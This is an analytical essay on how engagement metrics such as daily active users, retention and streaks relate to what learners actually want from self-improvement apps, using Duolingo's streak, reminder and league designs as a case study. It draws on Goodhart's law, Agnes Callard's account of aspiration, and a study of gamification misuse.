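# Engagement metrics and users' aspirations in self-improvement apps and AI companions

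## What the apps promise, what they measure, and how the two come apart

A woman who wants to talk to people in Spanish installs a language app. The app counts the days on which she finishes a lesson, and after four months the count is 120. This count accurately records her attendance, but it gives only indirect evidence of how well she can hold a conversation in Spanish.

People use self-improvement apps to get better at something, such as a language, a sport or meditation. The companies that make them earn money mostly from subscriptions and advertising, so they need people to keep coming back, and they closely track how many do. Companion chatbots are a newer, related group of AI products, which companies design for a continuing personal relationship with the user. Some companies also present them as an aid to personal growth. In both groups, the company promises a change in the person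 but measures the person's use of the product. Use and change often go together, since learning a language, for example, takes time. But use can also rise without the promised change, particularly when a company repeatedly adjusts its product to increase use.

### Engagement metrics

An engagement metric measures how much people use an app, for example by days active, minutes spent, messages sent or return visits. A common one is daily active users (DAU), the number of different people who use an app on a given day. The language app Duolingo had 64.9 million daily active users in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Someone who does one short exercise adds as much to DAU as someone who studies for an hour.

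Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated time. Duolingo's version, as Pulse 2.0 reported, is the share of current daily users who return the next day. In the second quarter of 2026 it reached a record 84%, about one percentage point above the year before. A company would work hard for one point because it can lengthen the average unbroken run of daily use. If every user had the same fixed chance r of returning each day, the average run would be 1/(1 − r) days, which is about 5.9 days at 83% and 6.25 days at 84%, or 6% longer. Real users differ widely, so this is only an illustration. Apps display a run of this kind to users as a streak, a count of consecutive days on which they did a required action.

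Companies find out what raises these numbers by running A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what the users do. Half the users might get a reminder at noon and half at eight in the evening. If more of the evening group return the next day, the company moves everyone to the evening reminder. Because the assignment is random, a large enough test gives good evidence that the timing of the reminder caused the difference. But that evidence covers only the outcomes the company recorded. The company can't tell from two weeks of data on return visits whether either reminder helped anyone learn Spanish.

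In November 2026, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told investors that the company runs hundreds of A/B tests a week and that they have mainly improved retention (Sanders, *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, 2026). Duolingo ran about 90% more experiments in the latest month than a year before.

PYMNTS's *Duolingo Bets on User Growth to Outpace AI Disruption* carried a statement in which von Ahn named user growth and better teaching together as the priorities for 2026. In AllMind's transcript, *DUOL Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, management planned to teach languages better, improve the free version and develop the newer subjects of math, music and chess, and said that "All of this is in service of growing DAUs faster", with a goal of 100 million daily users in 2028. Management was addressing shareholders, and might order these priorities differently for teachers. The staff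 bonus is stronger evidence of the company's priorities. Duolingo set aside $11.4 million in one quarter for a company-wide bonus that depends on a DAU growth goal, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Von Ahn has also put engagement ahead of quick money. The Next Web described him accepting slower growth in bookings to do so, after which the shares fell 14%.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. The learner's 120 days are a reasonable proxy for her Spanish, because people who practise on more days generally learn more. When Duolingo (2025) announced that it had passed 50 million daily users, von Ahn spoke of making the product "even more engaging and efficacious" as a single task. Whether it is a single task depends on how well the proxy still tracks learning once a company tries to increase it.

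Goodhart's law is the standard statement of the worry. Most people know Marilyn Strathern's version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*), which she wrote about audit in British universities. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Strathern popularized it a year later.

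Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Each is easy to imagine in a language app.

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on the proxy also selects for whatever else drives it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The learners with the most days are partly the keenest and partly those with a long train ride.
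- Extremal: the correlation holds over the usual range and fails outside it. Thirty days of practice may indicate a good deal about a beginner, while the difference between day 970 and day 1,000 may indicate almost nothing. *Embedded Agency* treats this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without the first producing the second. Keen learners open the app often and also learn a lot. A notification that gets a less keen learner to open the app leaves her keenness where it was.
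- Adversarial: somebody games the proxy, for example by repeating the easiest lesson at five to midnight.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large discrepancies are rare enough, a high score still mostly reflects the goal. If the distribution has a long tail, a few versions of a product will score extremely well for reasons unrelated to the goal, and a search for the highest score will tend to find them. A company that runs hundreds of tests a week on retention is conducting such a search. The possible result is proxy drift, a gap between proxy and goal that grows as someone repeatedly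 adjusts a product, a model or their own habits to raise the proxy.

### Aspiration

One remedy is to measure the goal directly, which works for some learners. A nurse who must pass a Spanish exam to get a job knows her goal, and the exam measures it. Other learners cannot specify their goal in that way. The philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about such people.

Callard defines aspiration as a rational process in which people "work to care about" something new (quoted in Katsafanas, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, 2019). The aspirant only partly understands the value she is trying to acquire, and part of her work is to understand it better. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard describes entering graduate school in classics. If asked beforehand what she hoped to get out of it, she would have said something vague about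 a fulfilling life. She began to see what was good about the work only while doing it, as she composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin.

Callard contrasts this with self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve values she already has and can see in advance what she will gain. Her examples in *Aspiration* include building a larger vocabulary to get through translation exercises faster and jogging to have more energy. Her chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) adds joining a gym for one's health. By these examples, much of what people do with phone apps is self-cultivation, which makes *Aspiration* harder to apply to them. Learning a language can be either, though, and *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson 2024) points out that people learning Attic Greek are among Callard's aspirants. The woman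 with 120 days may want Spanish for a trip in June, or she may dimly sense that she could have a life in Spanish, with its own friends and jokes, which she cannot describe because she has never lived it.

Aspiration here means the effort to acquire a value or ability that one does not yet fully have or understand, which is slightly broader than Callard's definition. It includes learning to be fluent, because a beginner does not know what fluency is like or which parts of it she will come to care about.

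This makes it hard for a company to find out what it should aim for on her behalf. Her clicks show what appeals to her now, and her survey answers show what she can now put into words. She is trying to change both, so neither can define the target. Callard makes a parallel argument that university students don't fit the model of a consumer, even though they shop for courses, review them and often go into debt to pay for them. An ideal consumer knows her own needs before she enters the store and can check the purchase against them, whereas students go to college to acquire that knowledge. Callard admits that this picture of consumers is a cartoon, since real shoppers sometimes aspire too. She also rejects what she calls the parental model, in which teachers know what is good for students and steer them towards it, because it suits small children but is disrespectful to adults.

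A company that decides design questions by A/B tests on return visits is applying the consumer model, because it counts each return as evidence that the user got what she wanted. A company that overrode its users' wishes for the sake of their future fluency would be applying the parental model. Callard's alternative is a helper who supports the aspirant's own work without replacing it. Aspirants need such help, and they are vulnerable to other people's assessments of whether they are getting it right, so whoever makes those assessments has a good deal of influence over them. An aspirant who believed she was already who she should be would have no reason to go on. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard describes her own weakness for flatterers, who tell people that they already are who they should be.

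Wolfson thinks that Callard makes the aspirant too ignorant. On his reading, she already partly grasps what she aspires to, wants it and takes some pleasure in it, and this drives her to continue. If he is right, companies should take learners' reports more seriously than Callard's account suggests. A beginner in Spanish can often tell that a drill bores her and that a half-understood song does not, and both facts bear on how her learning is going. Her enjoyment would also be evidence, provided that she is enjoying the Spanish itself. Her reports would still not determine the goal, because Wolfson agrees that she cannot fully describe the value at the start.

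### Proleptic reasons, and the case for streaks

Someone who cannot yet see the full value of an activity still needs a reason to do it. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that a "proleptic reason" can temporarily motivate her until she grasps that value. According to Callard, a person acting on a proleptic reason knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. The reason has a proximate face, which consists of things that appeal to her as she is, and a distal face, which reflects the motives of the person she is trying to become.

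Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class who wants a good grade. She promises herself chocolate if she listens to a symphony a little longer, and she imagines walking into a concert hall as someone who loves music. A person who already loved music would need none of this. Katsafanas, retelling the example, names this aspirant Jane and compares her with Brad, who wants only the grade. The two may behave alike for weeks, but Jane would reject a method that got her the grade without bringing her closer to appreciating music, while Brad would be happy with it. Callard told Marshall that the aspirant is also embarrassed that grades matter to her.

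The best defence of streaks and badges is that they give beginners a reason to practise before the skill is rewarding. Someone new to Spanish gets very little out of the language because she can hardly say anything in it, but she can care about a streak right away. It keeps her practising until she can follow a film or make someone laugh, and by then she enjoys Spanish enough to continue without the streak.

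The music example also suggests two signs that a streak is scaffolding. The learner would give it up if she found that it no longer helped her learn Spanish, and she should need it less as she improves. A company could test for the second sign by hiding the streak count from randomly chosen long-term users and seeing how many keep practising.

Callard's book can also be used to argue the other side. In a passage she quoted to Marshall, she lists things that tempt an aspirant to give up, including candy, television and video games, which share a "more immediately intelligible form of value". A badge has that kind of value too. It can be the proximate face of a learner's reason for studying Spanish, or an easier goal that she ends up pursuing instead of Spanish, and a record of her visits will look much the same either way.

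Katsafanas doubts that proleptic reasons are needed. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge, and those motives kept him at it. Running grew easier, he noticed new things to like about it, and in the end he loved it for its own sake. He thinks ordinary reasons explain the whole change, because their balance shifted over time. The defence of streaks depends little on who is right, since both philosophers allow that an outside inducement can get someone started. But Katsafanas's early motives kept him running, so he could discover what was good about it. A streak can work in the same way only if the daily action is close enough to using Spanish, and matching words to pictures for two minutes may not be.

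### Three kinds of displacement

A proxy can displace a goal in the company's decisions, in the user's motives, or in the mix of people who keep using the product. People tend to treat these as the same problem, but each requires different evidence.

In the first case, the company optimizes the proxy. The learner may want to learn Spanish just as much as before, but her lessons have become shorter and easier because those versions did better in tests. Evidence of this can be found in the product and in what people learn from it, and the company can remedy it by changing what it measures.

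In the second case the user comes to care about the proxy itself, as if Jane had become Brad. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in which a simplified, often numerical version of a person's rich values replaces them in her motivation. It can happen without a company that has bad incentives, since anyone can start a streak with a wall calendar and a pen. Nor would a company necessarily fix it by choosing a better metric, because a learner can become as attached to a test score as to a count of days.

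In the third case nobody's motives change, but the people who stay are mostly those who liked the proxy from the beginning. Suppose that 1,000 people join a Spanish-learning app. Half of them enjoy keeping up a count of days, and 95% of them return from one week to the next. The other half care only about learning Spanish and find the count tiresome, and 85% of them return each week. After ten weeks, about 299 of those who enjoy the count remain, along with about 98 of the others. If the company now runs an A/B test on its remaining users, three quarters of the people in it will like counting days, and features that please them will tend to win.

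Those figures are invented, and there is little direct evidence of this kind of selection, but Duolingo offers a recent example of a company recruiting people through an outside reward. In 2026 it ran joint promotions with the mobile games Brawl Stars and Eggy Party, in which players earned rewards by returning to Duolingo on several days. According to Sanders, von Ahn said that these users retained well because the requirement helped establish a habit. Some of them may now be absorbed in a language, but the retention figure is also consistent with their having acquired only the habit.

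If a single survey finds that users in their second year care more about their streaks than newcomers do, it cannot show whether those users' motives changed or whether users who cared less about streaks had quit. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people about their motives in the first week and then follow all of them, including those who quit.

### A model of time and progress

A change can pass a well-run test and still set learners back. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a learner's progress equals the time she spends multiplied by her progress per minute, and both factors equal 1 before any change.

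The company tries a new feature that increases the time people spend by 20% but lowers their progress per minute by 10%, perhaps because users now spend some of their time on animations and prizes. Total progress becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, a gain of 8%. A different feature also increases time by 20% but lowers progress per minute by 25%, so total progress becomes 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90, a loss of 10%. If the company measures only time, it will count both features as equal improvements.

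With 20% more time in the app, a learner breaks even if her progress per minute falls by one sixth, since 1/1.2 is about 0.83. The extra time is then useless to her, and a larger drop leaves her worse off. These two cases correspond roughly to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. To tell the two features apart, the company would also have to measure progress per minute, for instance by giving both groups the same Spanish test some months later.

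The effect compounds. If the company adopts both features, time spent rises by 44% while progress falls by about 3%, because 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.972. After five such pairs, people would be spending six times as long in the app and learning 13% less than at the start. No company raises time spent by 20% ten times in a row, but many smaller gains with the same mixed effects on progress would produce the same result more slowly. Time spent would still rise steadily, which would look like success.

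Even with the good feature, the learner spends 20% more time to make 8% more progress, and the model assigns no value to what else she might have done with the extra time.

The strongest argument in the companies' defence is that most of the gain from retention comes from people who would otherwise have quit. A learner who practises Spanish for ten minutes a day and gives up after two weeks has practised for 140 minutes. If a streak keeps her going for a year, she practises for 3,650. Even if her progress per minute fell by 96%, she would still learn slightly more in total. This argument probably holds for many casual users, but it assumes that the alternative to the app is no Spanish at all. Some people leave for an evening class or a tutor, and a user who leaves because she has moved to Mexico City and now speaks Spanish all day lowers the retention rate as much as one who gave up.

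## Duolingo's streak: from a self-set goal to one lesson a day

Several people who worked on Duolingo's growth have publicly described what they tried, including the tests that failed. In 2018, daily active users were growing by less than 10% a year, and investors wanted faster growth. Jorge Mazal, then head of product, recalls in *How Duolingo reignited user growth* that he first tried copying other companies. His team borrowed a counter from the puzzle game Gardenscapes, giving learners a limited number of chances to answer before they had to start a lesson over. Retention did not change. A referral scheme modelled on Uber's brought in only 3% more new users, because the reward was a free month of the paid version, which Duolingo's most active users already had.

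### The growth model

Mazal then looked for a number the company could work on instead of DAU itself. He had worked at Zynga, which made FarmVille and separately tracked how many new, regular and returning players came back each week. MyFitnessPal, where he had also worked, had used the same rates to forecast its growth. Duolingo's version works by the day and puts everyone who has ever used the app into exactly one of seven groups.

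| Group | Who is in it | Part of DAU? |
|---|---|---|
| New | Active today for the first time ever | Yes |
| Current | Active today and on at least one of the six days before | Yes |
| Reactivated | Active today after 7 to 29 days away | Yes |
| Resurrected | Active today after 30 days or more away | Yes |
| At-risk weekly | Inactive today, active in the six days before | No |
| At-risk monthly | Inactive for a week, active earlier in the month | No |
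| Dormant | Inactive for about a month or longer | No |

A learner who does her first lesson on Monday is a new user. If she returns on Tuesday she becomes a current user. If she doesn't, she is an at-risk weekly user until she comes back or a week has gone by. The model has a rate for each such move. The current user retention rate (CURR) is the share of one day's current users who are active again the next day, and it is the figure that reached 84% in 2026. Erin Gustafson, the data scientist who built the model with Mazal and others, gave the formulas on Duolingo's blog. The number of current users C on day t is

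C(t) = CURR × C(t−1) + NURR × N(t−1) + RURR × R(t−1) + SURR × S(t−1) + iWAURR × A(t−1)

N, R, S and A are the previous day's new, reactivated, resurrected and at-risk weekly users, and the rate in front of each is the share of that group active today. The model uses only dates of activity.

The team simulated raising one rate by 2% every quarter for three years while holding the others constant. Raising CURR increased forecast DAU five times as much as raising the next-best rate, the share of at-risk weekly users who return. Gustafson gives the increase as 2% a month, but Mazal's quarterly figure is more plausible because 2% a month would double a rate over three years, which is impossible for a rate that starts above 50%.

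CURR has such a large effect because current users who return stay in the same group, where the higher rate applies to them again the next day. Their expected run of daily use is 1/(1 − CURR), or 20 days at 95% and about 33 days at 97%. If 10,000 people join from the other groups each day, the group levels off at 10,000/(1 − CURR), or 200,000 people at 95% and about 333,000 at 97%. The two-point rise in retention therefore makes both the run and the group two thirds larger, whereas 2% more arrivals would make the group only 2% larger.

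Word of mouth adds to this. In *The secret to Duolingo's exponential growth*, Colombo (2024), who helped to run growth at Duolingo, imagines an app with 100,000 daily users, where every five users bring in one friend a day. The app stays at 100,000 if it keeps 80% of its users from one day to the next, but at 81% it grows by 1% a day and has about 108,000 users on the eighth day. Real growth is slower because real users recruit far fewer friends. In another example, Colombo assumes a tenth of this recruitment rate.

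Duolingo set up a retention team with CURR as its target. Mazal reports that over four years DAU rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, CURR rose by 21%, and the daily loss of current users fell by over 40%. If the 21% is a relative increase, the last two figures imply that CURR rose from roughly 66% to 80%, and the average run from about three days to five. With the same number of arrivals, this would have made the group of current users about 1.7 times as large. The rest of the growth must have come from more people arriving, some of them friends of users the company had kept. Mazal partly credits other work, such as international expansion, social features and TikTok.

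Mazal also writes that the "quality of the user base" improved, because the share of daily users with a streak of at least seven days had almost tripled, to more than half. These users are better in the sense that they are more likely to return, refer friends and subscribe. They may well have learned more too, but he gives no figures on that.

Jackson Shuttleworth, who leads the retention team, defended the focus on one number in a podcast interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Behind the product* (2024). In his view, people who have to raise a metric can easily decide what to work on, while people who have to make a feature better can get lost in what "better" means. This advantage explains much of the appeal of proxies. But the hard question is what counts as better for someone learning a language, and a team can work on raising CURR without answering it.

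### From a points goal to a single lesson

The retention team began working on the streak after one of its product managers noticed that people who had reached a ten-day streak were much less likely to quit. Mazal says much of this was clearly a selection effect, since keen people both keep streaks and stay, but the company found the pattern interesting enough to invest in the streak. By December 2024 it had run more than 600 experiments on the streak in four years, and Shuttleworth called the streak its biggest growth lever. More than nine million users had streaks of over a year.

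Duolingo had a streak from its launch, but the original rule was stricter than one lesson a day. Users chose a daily goal in experience points (XP), which they earned by doing exercises. A casual learner might choose 10 points and a serious one 50. A day counted towards the streak only if the user reached that goal. Two 30-day streaks could therefore represent very different amounts of work, but each meant that the user had met their chosen goal every day.

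The rule also penalized users who set higher goals. Someone who had chosen 50 points could do several lessons and still lose her streak, while someone who had chosen 10 kept hers with less work. Around the time Shuttleworth joined, Duolingo tested a rule under which any single lesson extended the streak. He says the test produced a huge gain in daily active users and was one of the most important the company ran.

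Part of the reason is that the new streak was easier to keep. It was also easier to understand, because people who open a language app think of doing a lesson, and few think in points. A third reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. Shuttleworth finds that once users have a streak of about a week, their reluctance to lose it brings them back. The new rule gave a streak to many active learners who had none under the old rule.

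People might have cared less about a streak that had nothing to do with their own goals, but Shuttleworth said the company saw no sign of this. He cited the rise in DAU, which only counts how many people came back. A learner who used to do four lessons to reach her goal could now stop after one, and DAU would count her the same. Shuttleworth said his team checks that changes to the streak do not hurt learning, but he gave no figures for this change.

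Under the new rule, learners no longer choose how much they must do each day to keep a streak. A woman preparing for a trip in June and a man keeping up his school French both need one lesson a day. Learners set the old points goal themselves, and missing it showed them that their plan was not working, although points were a poor measure of learning and some people surely set the goal without much thought. Now a learner's streak can grow every day for a year while she falls short of her plan each day.

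Duolingo then tried making the streak even easier. Many people began a lesson without finishing it, so the company tested a version that required only one exercise. DAU did not change, and Duolingo dropped the idea. Shuttleworth explained that nobody thinks of answering one question as something to do each day, and that the users affected by the change were the least engaged imaginable. A teacher might have rejected the idea because one exercise is too little practice to count. Duolingo reached the same decision by looking at DAU, but it would have kept the change if DAU had risen.

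The company turned down a gain at least once. Shuttleworth's team tested a display of points ticking up during the lesson, and it won the test. But the lesson screen was where people learned, and von Ahn, who reviews every experiment, asked what the display would lead to. Shuttleworth had no good answer, and they removed it to keep the lesson free of distraction. Shuttleworth added that beliefs at the company have since changed and that something similar could work now.

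### The goal that Duolingo threw away

Duolingo later brought goals back to the streak in another form. It began telling people who started a streak that they would be about seven times more likely to finish their course if they reached 30 days. The message raised retention, so the team tested other lengths, then a version that let users decline the 30-day goal and get an easier one. Offering the easier goal helped, but just adding a button to decline helped almost as much, apparently because it made accepting a deliberate choice. Changing the accept button from "continue" to "commit to my goal" produced another large gain.

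Shuttleworth told Lenny's Newsletter that in these early tests the user's answer applied only to that screen on that day and "was all thrown out". Even so, asking people to commit brought more of them back. Duolingo later built a proper feature for choosing among streak lengths. A version that preselected a harder goal, to save users a tap, did worse in testing, which supports Shuttleworth's view that the act of choosing accounted for most of the effect.

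Setting a goal may help people even if the app discards it, and some of these users probably practised more as a result. But without a record of the goal, the app cannot help them see whether they met it or revise it. The goal itself had also changed. Under the original rule users chose how much language practice to do in a day, whereas on the new screen they chose how long their streak should be, which is a goal about using the app.

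### Animations, freezes and course completion

In a post explaining the streak, Duolingo reported the effects of two changes to the app. A livelier animation on the screen after a lesson made new learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app seven days later. Letting people hold two streak freezes instead of one raised the number of daily active learners by 0.38%. The post also reported that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to complete their course, but this is a correlation and so weaker evidence of an effect.

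The first two are effects of changes the company made. Shuttleworth describes the second freeze as an experiment with separate groups, and given how Duolingo works, the animation was almost certainly tested the same way. Both effects are small, though 0.38% of ten million daily users would be 38,000 people.

The 3.6 is a correlation, and it could be this large even if streaks had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 newcomers, 200 are keen and have a 10% chance of finishing the course, while the other 800 have a 1% chance. Half of the keen ones reach a seven-day streak, and so do 5% of the rest. The 140 people with a streak will then finish at a rate of 7.4% and the 860 without one at 2.0%, a ratio of 3.6, even though the streak had no effect. Real streaks probably have some effect, but the 3.6 is no evidence of it. The other two figures do give evidence of cause, but neither concerns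 finishing a course. The figure of seven times that Duolingo showed its users has the same weakness as the 3.6.

A streak freeze protects a streak on a day when the user does no lesson. Duolingo justifies it with research from the University of Pennsylvania and UCLA in which people persisted better with a little slack than with rigid rules. According to Shuttleworth, allowing a second freeze lowered one of the growth model's rates, CURR, because more people took a day off, but it raised another by bringing back more of those who had missed a day, and this more than made up for the loss. Allowing three freezes worked no better than two, since people who stay away for longer are less likely to return. Users originally had to buy freezes with gems, the app's currency, which they can buy with money. Giving everyone two freezes at the start of a new streak was another large success, as was letting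 people win back a lost streak by doing a few extra lessons.

Each of these changes reduced the practice needed to reach a given streak length. This is proxy drift within the streak itself, and the retention team knows about it. Shuttleworth said that the company can almost always gain engagement, up to a point, by "cheapening the streak". He fears that it might one day go too far and millions of people with year-long streaks would stop caring about them, which from his position would be an "extinction-level event". One of his colleagues informally guards the streak's sanctity, and the app turns the streak gold for people who go a week without a freeze. These safeguards protect users' attachment to the number. They would also protect learning if users stopped caring about streaks that no longer reflected their progress, but Shuttleworth reports that users who rely on freezes still find their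 streaks meaningful.

### Reminders

Duolingo sends two daily notifications tied to the streak. The first is a practice reminder, sent 23½ hours after the user last practised. Users previously chose the time themselves. Shuttleworth said that the time people had practised the day before was a more reliable guide than the time they planned to practise, and that more complicated rules did no better. As with the points goal, the company replaced something the user had decided with something it could observe. This replacement is easier to defend, because a preferred time is mostly a guess about when one will be free, and the user loses little if an algorithm predicts this better.

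The second is the streak saver, an alert sent at ten in the evening to warn people who have not yet done their lesson that they are about to lose their streak. Mazal calls it the first big win in the work on streaks. Shuttleworth concedes that an alert at that hour could seem like spam, but says users generally welcome it because they care about their streaks. That is probably true of many of them. But because the alert arrives when they have little time left to study and risk losing their streak, the quickest lesson available will often seem the sensible choice.

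Duolingo used to choose its reminders at random from a pool of pre-written messages. In about 2019 it built a bandit algorithm, which tries all the messages and then mostly sends those that have led users to complete a lesson. Duolingo Research released the data behind the algorithm, which covers 200 million reminders and records whether each user "converted" within two hours.

The engineers had to adapt the method in two ways. People with long streaks do a lesson whatever message they get, so a reminder written for them would seem more effective than it was. The engineers therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same kind of learner. They also found that a message is less effective when people have just seen it, so the algorithm lowers the scores of recently sent messages, then gradually raises them again, following the forgetting curve Duolingo uses to model how people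 forget words. Within weeks, more learners were completing lessons more often, and the company counted tens of thousands of new learners who had returned. A completed lesson is a better measure of success than a tap on a notification, but the algorithm receives no information about which lesson it was or whether the learner remembered anything from it.

The team could freely change the timing, pictures and wording of notifications, but it needed a strong justification and von Ahn's approval to send more of them. Mazal traces this rule, "protect the channel", to a warning from the head of Groupon, a company that sold discount vouchers by email. Groupon had sent one email a day. It tested a second, which raised its metrics, and kept adding more until it was sending as many as five. Then, almost overnight, people stopped responding. Each test had looked good because it could not measure the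 slow loss of people who unsubscribed or stopped reading, and those people did not come back when a test ended.

Colombo describes how Duolingo applies the rule. The company measures how many notifications it must send to gain one daily user, and regards about 30 as quite good. A "streak saver" notification, sent the night after someone has used a freeze, needed only 3.6. An alert about a Saturday bonus hour needed about 130, so Duolingo dropped the alert, although it raised the number of daily users, and redesigned the bonus to work without it. Practice reminders stop after seven days of absence, with a last message saying that they don't seem to be working. A test had shown that continuing would bring more people back, but Duolingo stopped at the point where another day's reminder gained noticeably less than the one before.

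Users benefit from this restraint, and Duolingo sends practice reminders only to people who opt in. 5% more people opted in when the request mentioned building a long-term habit instead of keeping a streak. But the company says it set the limit because annoyed users will stop responding. The rule uses a longer-term engagement metric to correct a short-term one, which prevents Groupon's mistake. It would not stop reminders that people were glad to get for years but that taught them little.

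### The case for daily habit

Duolingo has a serious answer to these criticisms. Shuttleworth said that the surest way to learn nothing from the app is to not return the next day, so he considers himself as much a learning manager as an engagement manager. Von Ahn had just made the same argument in public when asked how the company chooses between learning and engagement. He replied that everything it does is for engagement, because nobody learns from an app they have stopped opening. Duolingo calls good study habits one of the toughest parts of learning a language. Shuttleworth pointed out that reaching an advanced level takes thousands of hours and that nobody can feel the difference one day makes. In the meantime, the streak gives learners a number they can see go up every day.

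Colombo adds that Duolingo's users want the habit. People who install a language app hope to keep using it, so they are partners in the company's effort to retain them, whereas people don't usually download a puzzle game hoping to play it for hours every day. This makes a reminder from Duolingo different from a game's reminder, and it is a fair reply to anyone who regards every streak as a trick.

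The argument is strongest for beginners, who are most likely to quit and who gain most from any practice. Shuttleworth's team runs a disproportionate number of its experiments on the first seven days, when each added day raises retention most. The argument is weaker for people who have kept at it for years, because coming back is necessary for learning but far from sufficient. Shuttleworth accepts that a company could simplify its app until people learned nothing, but he expects users would then stop caring. If they did, retention would fall and the company would notice.

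There is some reason to doubt that they would. If a streak were scaffolding like the kind Callard's music student uses, a learner would need it less as she improved. Mazal considers it a strength of streaks that they do the reverse, making users care a bit more each day about coming back. Duolingo likewise explains that as a streak grows, the pleasure of extending it fades and loss aversion motivates users instead. A board member, Bing Gordon, told the retention team that users care so much about their streaks because Duolingo does, and Shuttleworth agreed that the company displays streaks prominently to make users care about them. v21, a critic replying to a Twitter thread about Duolingo, granted that regular repetition helps people learn vocabulary but doubted that the connection could withstand Goodhart's law. Many people, v21 wrote, describe their streaks as compelling in a way that "supplants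 their desire to learn a language".

One such user, leejo (2022), wrote *It's Quite Hard to Lose a Duolingo Streak* in July 2022, after passing 3,000 days and then realizing that the app had probably taught nothing useful since 2018. If that date is right, Duolingo's metrics had counted about four years of perfect retention from someone who was no longer learning. A single blog post can't show how common this is, and leejo may well have learned a good deal in the early years. In its defence, Duolingo compares a good study habit to brushing one's teeth, which people do automatically. But an automatic action can outlast the reason for it, and leejo kept opening the app in idle moments after deciding to let the streak go. The app suggested using a freeze, and when the streak finally ended, it offered to restore it.

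## Duolingo's points and leagues, and what learners learn

A learner needs only one lesson a day to keep her streak, but experience points (XP) give her a reason to do more. Every further lesson earns more XP, and each week Duolingo ranks learners by how much they have earned.

### Weekly leagues

Within each league, Duolingo randomly assigns learners to groups of 30 that compete for a week to earn the most XP. Those who finish near the top move up to a harder league, those near the bottom drop to an easier one, and everyone starts the next week from zero. Diamond is the highest league.

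Mazal adapted the design from FarmVille 2, which he had worked on at Zynga. Duolingo already had a leaderboard for competing with friends and family, but it had little effect on retention. At Zynga, Mazal had guessed that players care more about rivals who play as much as they do than about rivals they know, since many of their friends have stopped playing. Zynga's tests supported this. Leagues match such rivals automatically, because the most active people move up each week and then compete with each other. For Duolingo, Mazal left out the extra tasks that FarmVille players had to complete, entered everyone by default, and made the first league easy enough to win through regular study.

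The new leaderboard raised total learning time by 17% and tripled the number of highly engaged learners, who spend at least an hour a day on the app five days a week. One-day and seven-day retention also rose by statistically significant amounts, and Mazal calls the feature the retention team's first breakthrough.

"Learning time" here means time spent on the app. If progress is time multiplied by progress per minute, someone who spends 17% more time still makes more progress unless her progress per minute falls by more than about 14.5%. Mazal gives no test scores, so learners' overall progress could have risen or fallen.

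The extra time may also have been spread unevenly among learners. If highly engaged learners had accounted for 17% of all learning time before the launch, and each newcomer to the group had doubled her time to get there, tripling the group would account for the whole increase. Nobody else would have studied any longer. These figures are invented, but the example shows why it matters how the heaviest users spend their time.

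### What misuse looks like

In *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Hadi Mogavi, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied learners who became so fixated on points, badges and rankings that they got distracted from learning. The researchers call this gamification misuse, where gamification means using game elements outside games. With Duolingo's permission, they searched its forums for 29 words, including "league", "streak", "cheat" and "useless", and took up to 20 posts for each. This produced 357 posts and 30,618 comments from June 2012 to July 2021. They then interviewed 15 users for an average of 48 minutes each. All 15 considered themselves beginners or close to it, and 11 were using only Duolingo to learn their language.

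Users described three harms: they learned less, they felt worse, and they thought cheating made the app unfair and set a bad example for new learners. The study divides their reasons into active ones, for which users took responsibility, and passive ones, where they felt pushed.

| Reason | Type | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Active | Climbing to the Ruby league without caring about the language |
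| Playfulness | Active | Using Duolingo purely as a game |
| Challenging the system | Active | Buying a hacking tool in protest at new XP rules |
| "Dark nudges" in the design | Passive | Dropping out of a league after a week of hard study |
| Compulsion | Passive | Doing countless lessons without memorizing anything |
| Herding | Passive | Cheating because the rest of the group seemed to be cheating |

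One user complained of dropping out of the Diamond league after scoring 800 points in a week. Duolingo labelled its suggested daily goal of 50 points "extreme", and meeting that goal every day earns 350 points a week. The user had earned more than twice as much but still went down, because the result depended on how many points 29 strangers had earned.

One interviewee spent many nights collecting XP and lost the desire to learn languages. On some days, this person recalled, "I was literally seeing real learning as an obstacle to my success in gamification." This is a clear description of value capture. Another had cheated to advance through the course and up the leaderboard, then got most answers wrong without cheating and lost all confidence in learning Chinese. A forum user described practising for six or seven hours, until three in the morning, with strain in the wrist and shoulder. Under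 Mazal's definition, someone who did this five days a week would have been a highly engaged learner.

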